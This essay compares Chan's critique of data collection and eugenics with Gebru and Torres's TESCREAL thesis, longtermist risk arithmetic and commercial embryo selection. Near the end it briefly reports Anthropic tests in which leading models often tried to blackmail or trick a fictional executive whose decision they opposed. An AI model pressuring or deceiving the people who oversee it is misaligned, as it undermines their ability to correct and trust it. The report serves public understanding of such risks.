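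*Hull-House Maps and Papers* (1895), by Addams, Holbrook and colleagues, showed lot by lot where the residents of one poor district came from and what each family earned. The data came from a federal survey of city slums that Congress had ordered. The Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, decided with his staff which facts to collect. Florence Kelley, a Hull House resident, chose the area to study, a third of a square mile, and supervised the work.

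Between April and July 1893, four government men visited every home and filled in forms covering nearly 20,000 people. Before Kelley sent the forms to Washington, another resident copied out each person's nationality, wages and weeks of unemployment. To find a family's weekly income, the residents multiplied each member's wage by the number of weeks worked, divided by 52 and added up the results. Agnes Holbrook then put the information on coloured maps.

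Immigrant authors wrote the book's chapters on the Bohemians and the Italians, but the families on the maps had little say in the project. Holbrook admitted the "personal impertinence" of many of the questions and hoped that an informed public would demand better conditions. Lohr notes in *Statistical Legacy of Hull-House Maps and Papers* that the maps showed wages at particular addresses, whereas Wright published only summary tables.

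Some of the contents are uncomfortably close to the data Chan condemns. Holbrook thought the maps might supply points for and against restricting immigration. Schultz (2016), in *The “Real” and the “Imagined” Neighborhood*, notes that the chapter on child labour included a doctor's measurements of "defective" factory children. The purpose was different, since the book attributed people's condition to poverty and working conditions. But if purpose is what separates Hull House from the eugenicists, data work is not benign just because people outside the universities collect the data locally.

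An earlier survey led to more change than the maps did. In 1892 the Illinois labour bureau paid Kelley 50 cents a form to record conditions in sweatshops. She and the other agents followed every rumour of a workshop and found 666, with 10,933 workers. In *Florence Kelley and the Hull-House Maps*, Lohr says the bureau's report and Kelley's testimony helped persuade the legislature to pass a factory law in 1893. The law barred children under 14 from the workshops, separated workshops from living quarters and limited women's work to eight hours a day. Kelley became the state inspector who enforced it. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down the eight-hour limit in 1895, and a new governor dismissed her in 1897.

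The maps came out two years after the law, in a single printing of 1,000 copies. W. E. B. Du Bois modelled his 1899 study of Black Philadelphia on the project, but the historian Schultz thinks the maps did lasting harm. Kelley had picked the worst blocks, and the maps left out the churches and the residents' view of where they lived. The Tarsitanos, an Italian family who did not think of themselves as poor, had saved enough by 1907 to buy a brick house with a shop in the mapped "slum". The slum label spread to better blocks nearby, which officials eventually judged suitable for clearance. In 1963 the Italian parish lost its new school to make way for the University of Illinois.

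### A county directory

The people concerned have had more say in an online directory of social services in Champaign County, a present-day project of Chan's Community Data Clinic. The School of Information Sciences' *Community Data Clinic partners with Champaign County social services* (2020) describes how the directory began in partnership with the Cunningham Township Supervisor's Office, a local welfare agency. Early in the pandemic, calls to 211, a telephone line that refers people to housing, food and mental health services, were 41 per cent higher than a year before. Families sometimes travelled to a food pantry only to find it closed.

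The partners built a website where service providers update their own listings and visitors can report mistakes. According to the Community Data Clinic's *Champaign County Resources*, they worked with 45 providers, clients and other directories through workshops and demonstrations, and the site now covers more than 1,000 services. Providers and users therefore supply much of the data and helped design the site, though it isn't clear who decides when they disagree. The clinic's figures count listings and participants, so they don't show how many people found food or a bed sooner.

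### Could such projects govern large AI systems?

The directory depends on people who know when an entry is wrong and can get it changed, which is hard to reproduce on a large scale. McBeath (2026), in *Rooted in Innovation, Powered by Partnership*, reports that another of the clinic's projects, which teaches digital skills, trained 36 participants in 2025. A leading chatbot has hundreds of millions of users in different countries, and no series of workshops could settle how it should answer all of them. Some decisions can't be made locally. If a model can help people break into computer networks, a town that refuses to use it can still be attacked by people elsewhere who use it.

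Communities could do part of the job. They can reject a system, as Illinois did with Proctorio, and they can collect evidence of errors that a developer's tests miss. Timnit Gebru would prefer developers to build small systems for one task, which communities would also find easier to oversee. But Crooks and Currie (2021) warn in *Numbers will not save us* that data activism can leave communities responsible for documenting harms the state already knows about.

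The legislature responded to Kelley's sweatshop survey with a factory law that gave her a staff of eleven and the power to destroy infected goods. Data pluralism doesn't provide such powers, so a community that wanted to restrain an AI company would also need a regulator, probably a national one.

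## Chan beside Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument and other critics

Gebru states her preference for small systems in a paper she wrote with the philosopher Émile Torres, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after losing her job at Google. Torres belonged to the longtermist movement for years before turning against it. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

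### From Galton to AGI

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first, which began with Galton, worked through reproduction and so needed many generations to change a population. The second followed the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s and promised to improve people within a single generation. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that supporters of the second wave deny sharing the prejudices of the first, and that Gebru and Torres doubt this denial.

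Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. He thought humanity could transcend itself as a species, whereas earlier eugenicists had mostly hoped to improve the human stock or stop it getting worse.

Globaia describes the other ideologies in its digest of the paper. Extropians, a libertarian group that formed in the late 1980s, expected intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit. Singularitarians expect a self-improving AI to overtake humans very quickly. Modern cosmists, chiefly the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want our posthuman descendants to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Torres regards all three as facets of transhumanism, according to Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*.

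The last three movements in the acronym, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, are less obviously related to transhumanism. Rationalists, who gathered around the website LessWrong from 2009, train themselves to reason with fewer biases. Torres thinks effective altruists become longtermists once they include everyone who might live in the far future among the people they try to help.

Gebru and Torres support the connection mostly with evidence about particular people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Torres says the acronym began as shorthand because listing such affiliations for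 every person had become unmanageable. The acronym fits Bostrom better than it fits someone who gives a tenth of their salary to a malaria charity.

Some of the evidence is about prejudice. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the email. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he also listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. Eugenicists had long feared this, but Bostrom did not think it urgent, because IQ scores had been rising and he expected genetic engineering to arrive long before evolution made much difference.

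In a more recent example, Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a metric that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people's potential value to its cause. Candidates with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only those with an IQ above 120 could earn them. Work on AI scored highest, and work on poverty or climate scored low.

Gebru and Torres's last step is to link these ideologies to AGI. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Thiel and Musk were early investors in DeepMind, whose stated goal was AGI, and Musk later co-founded OpenAI. Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, but maintain that the views drive the race to build it. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry,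 Torres goes further and says the race emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission".

Gebru and Torres make a good case about how several AI companies began. Their argument is a weaker explanation of why the race continues, since Google and Microsoft would want a product that might replace much office work even without cosmism. Mother Jones (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion, which is enough to attract investors who know nothing about transhumanism.

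Gebru and Torres propose that developers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. An engineer who builds a tool to transcribe Amharic can collect recordings of different speakers, count the errors and state what the tool is for, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a system that is supposed to do anything. Gebru and Torres add that such systems use huge amounts of energy and data, and that talk of a superhuman machine distracts from companies' responsibility for what they sell.

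The testing argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes AGI as the field's goal, but mainly because researchers cannot agree on what it is. A developer could answer the testing argument by saying that it can still test a general system for particular dangers and restrict some uses. That is better than nothing, but customers would still discover the untested uses themselves.

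### Bostrom's arithmetic

Longtermists have an argument for their priorities that doesn't mention improving people. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the effective altruist careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that people can go on solving civilisation's other problems if it survives, but not otherwise.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, attached numbers to this. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Now suppose someone reduces the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

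10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a tiny reduction in risk would be worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom called the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Torres often quotes a far larger figure that includes them, 10⁵⁸ future people, but the argument doesn't depend on the larger number.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations like this one are inflated. One of his objections is about cumulative risk, since humanity gets all 10¹⁶ lives only if it survives ten million centuries. To have even one chance in a hundred million of surviving that long, it would have to keep the average risk per century below about two in a million.

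Many longtermists think the present risk is far higher than that. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries after surviving this one. At Bostrom's population, those centuries would contain five billion lives, and multiplying by 10⁻⁸ gives 50 expected lives instead of a hundred million.

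Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. If there is a one per cent chance that humanity becomes almost perfectly safe after this century, the same calculation gives about a million expected lives. But nearly all of that result depends on the one per cent figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it.

A better reply, I think most readers would agree, is to leave the distant future out.

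About eight billion people are alive now, and cutting their risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. Whether anyone can cut it by that much is a factual question, and the answer does not depend on posthumans or on where longtermism came from.

Torres objects to longtermism on moral grounds, and told Truthdig's audience that reading about utopian movements that turned violent was one reason for leaving it. If the goal is utopia and only total consequences count, almost any means can look justified. Torres quotes Bostrom, who called the worst disasters of the twentieth century "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Longtermists can answer that it is possible to care about the future without violating anyone's rights for its sake, and that longtermism allows for this because it is defined as treating the future as *a*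 key priority. The warning still applies to anyone who judges actions only by their total consequences.

### Ranking people or replacing them

| | Chan | Gebru and Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Immigration control and eugenic research | Transhumanism and the founders of the AGI movement |
| Evidence | Laws, archives and present-day data systems | Writings, emails, funding and shared memberships |
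| Main target | Institutions that score and sort people | The attempt to build AGI and a posthuman future |
| Remedy | Data pluralism and solidarity between communities | Narrow, testable systems, with rules on data and labour |

Roughly, Chan attacks the ranking of people, while Gebru and Torres attack the plan to enhance or replace them. Most cases fit this reading. Proctorio and ImmigrationOS sort people without enhancing anyone. Gebru and Torres would still attack a transhumanist who wanted free life extension for everyone, even though that person would rank nobody.

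The Centre for Effective Altruism's scoring metric fits less neatly, because it ranked people by IQ but is part of Gebru and Torres's evidence. They also object to effective altruists who cite Charles Murray with approval. But they use these examples to show that old attitudes survive among people who want a posthuman future. Their paper is about the effort to build AGI, and most of Chan's book doesn't depend on that effort.

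The difference matters most for the remedies. COMPAS had one task and outsiders could test it in detail, but they still could not agree on whether it was fair. Narrow systems can therefore do most of what Chan objects to. Her community projects were never meant to stop a company from training a larger model.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) brings the two concerns closer together. It builds on Gebru and Torres and uses the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" in these utopias leaves out Black and marginalised people. On that view, a plan to enhance humanity already involves ranking people, because someone has decided whose traits are worth keeping.

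Chan discussed her book with Gebru and Torres on 10 April 2025. Torres adopted Chan's term and called techno-eugenics an "existential threat" more probable than an asteroid striking the Earth, according to Data & Society. Asteroids of the size that killed the dinosaurs arrive about once in a hundred million years, so a threat could be more probable than that and still be very unlikely. Gebru complained that people now ask what a superintelligent machine will do, when they should ask what its builders are doing as they amass power and take data. In her quoted remark, Chan said that people already have the tools for "different conversations" about data and technology, and urged them to be brave.

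Gebru's complaint is fair when a company talks about its product as if nobody had built it, but it is also reasonable to ask how the systems behave. Mother Jones describes tests by Anthropic in which leading models, including Anthropic's own, often tried to blackmail or trick a fictional executive whose decision they opposed. A regulator would want to know about this behavior and about who trained the models.

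Of three other critics, Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton sociologist, is the closest to Chan. Harvard Gazette's *Future doesn’t have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin* (2025) reports that in lectures at Harvard that same week, she asked why Mars colonies are considered bold but free public transport impractical. The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’* records that she also called hype and doom "two sides of the same Bitcoin", which is very close to Chan's view of crisis and hype.

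The philosopher Alice Crary, who wrote *The toxic ideology of longtermism* in 2023, has argued that effective altruists judge the world from too abstract a standpoint and so neglect the institutions that cause much of the suffering they want to relieve.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, asks whether the promised futures are possible at all. He is sceptical about Mars settlements, uploaded minds and endless growth, though his doubts about AI have held up less well than those about Mars.

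### Does the bundle hold together?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote the best-known reply to the TESCREAL thesis, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is himself a transhumanist. They think the acronym turns a varied set of philosophies into a single sinister movement, and want a left-wing futurism instead. They repeated the argument in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*, which asks what is wrong with the acronym.

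"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for an argument that rests mostly on published writings and known donations. Transhumanism can also have a left-wing tradition and still have eugenic roots, since Haldane was a Marxist and many early eugenicists were socialists.

The complaint that the TESCREAL label groups together people with different views is harder to answer. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The bundle includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of AGI, as well as people racing to build it.

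Torres replies that the two camps want the same future of digital minds, space colonies and very long lives, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding transhumanist aims behind AI safety. Gebru's best example is Musk, who signed a 2023 public letter calling for a pause in AI development and launched his own AI company within months. She thinks he warns of apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company.

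That may well be right about Musk, but Yudkowsky has no competing model to sell. On whether companies should build AGI now, he is closer to Gebru and Torres than to Andreessen, who called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The TESCREAL bundle is useful for tracing where ideas came from, but much less useful for predicting what someone will support.

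Effective altruism raises a similar problem, because much of its money goes to global health. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to programmes such as malaria nets and vitamin A supplements. Gebru distrusts this side of the movement too. She disliked its reliance on data from the start, because it seemed to put an abstraction in place of contact with the people around you. That might be a good criticism of a charity, but it doesn't make the charity eugenic. Many first-wave eugenicists opposed helping the poor because it kept the supposedly unfit alive, and a donor who pays to keep poor children alive whatever their IQ is doing the opposite.

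### Choice, coercion and embryo selection

Defenders of enhancement say choice separates them from the eugenicists. California's doctors sterilised people under state law, whereas "liberal eugenics" would let parents decide. Torres thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. The usual argument is that if most well-off parents selected their children's traits, others would feel they had to do the same, and disabled people might get less support once the public saw their conditions as avoidable.

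This is a prediction about social pressure, which governments could reduce, for example by protecting disability services. Even if the prediction came true, the result would be a lesser wrong than forced sterilisation. Still, a programme can be eugenic without force, as Galton's positive eugenics was. State involvement doesn't settle whether a programme is eugenic either. Israel pays for IVF and genetic testing, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs, a fatal childhood disease, and few people would compare that to California's sterilisation law.

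Mother Jones reports how far the commercial version has progressed. Nucleus, which raised $3.5 million in a seed round led by Thiel's Founders Fund, offers to screen IVF embryos for IQ and hundreds of health conditions. Preventive, which works on editing embryos, started in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it aims only to prevent disease. The magazine also puts investment in such startups at $36.5 billion in 2024, but that figure must cover a far larger industry.

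Some people want to edit embryos for intelligence because they worry about AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, trying to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity. He decided that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing embryos, hoping that people born more intelligent would solve the problem. The founders of Bootstrap Bio gave the same reason for wanting to modify intelligence, but their company closed for lack of money.

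These cases partly support Gebru and Torres, since the same circle of people funds or promotes both AI and human enhancement. But Benson-Tilsen wants enhanced humans because he is afraid of AGI, while Gebru and Torres argue that people pursue AGI because they want to transcend humanity. An investor in both industries may also simply expect both to make a profit.

The technology is also much weaker than its sellers claim. A 2019 study in *Cell*, which Mother Jones cites, estimated that choosing among five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. The gain is small partly because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. Nucleus says the science has advanced since then. Editing an embryo for intelligence would mean changing many poorly understood parts of the genome at once. The United States, Britain and the European Union also prohibit editing embryos for reproduction.

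Chan's critique also overlaps most directly with Gebru and Torres's on embryo scoring, because parents use a predicted score to rank possible children in the hope of having a cleverer one. Jonathan Anomaly, the communications director of Herasight, another screening company, published a paper in 2018 called "Defending Eugenics" in which he, like Musk, worried that people with higher IQs were having too few children. Yet an embryo score is a narrow product that researchers can test, so Gebru and Torres's engineering remedy would not rule it out. To do that, a legislature would have to decide which traits clinics may select for, even if the scores were accurate.
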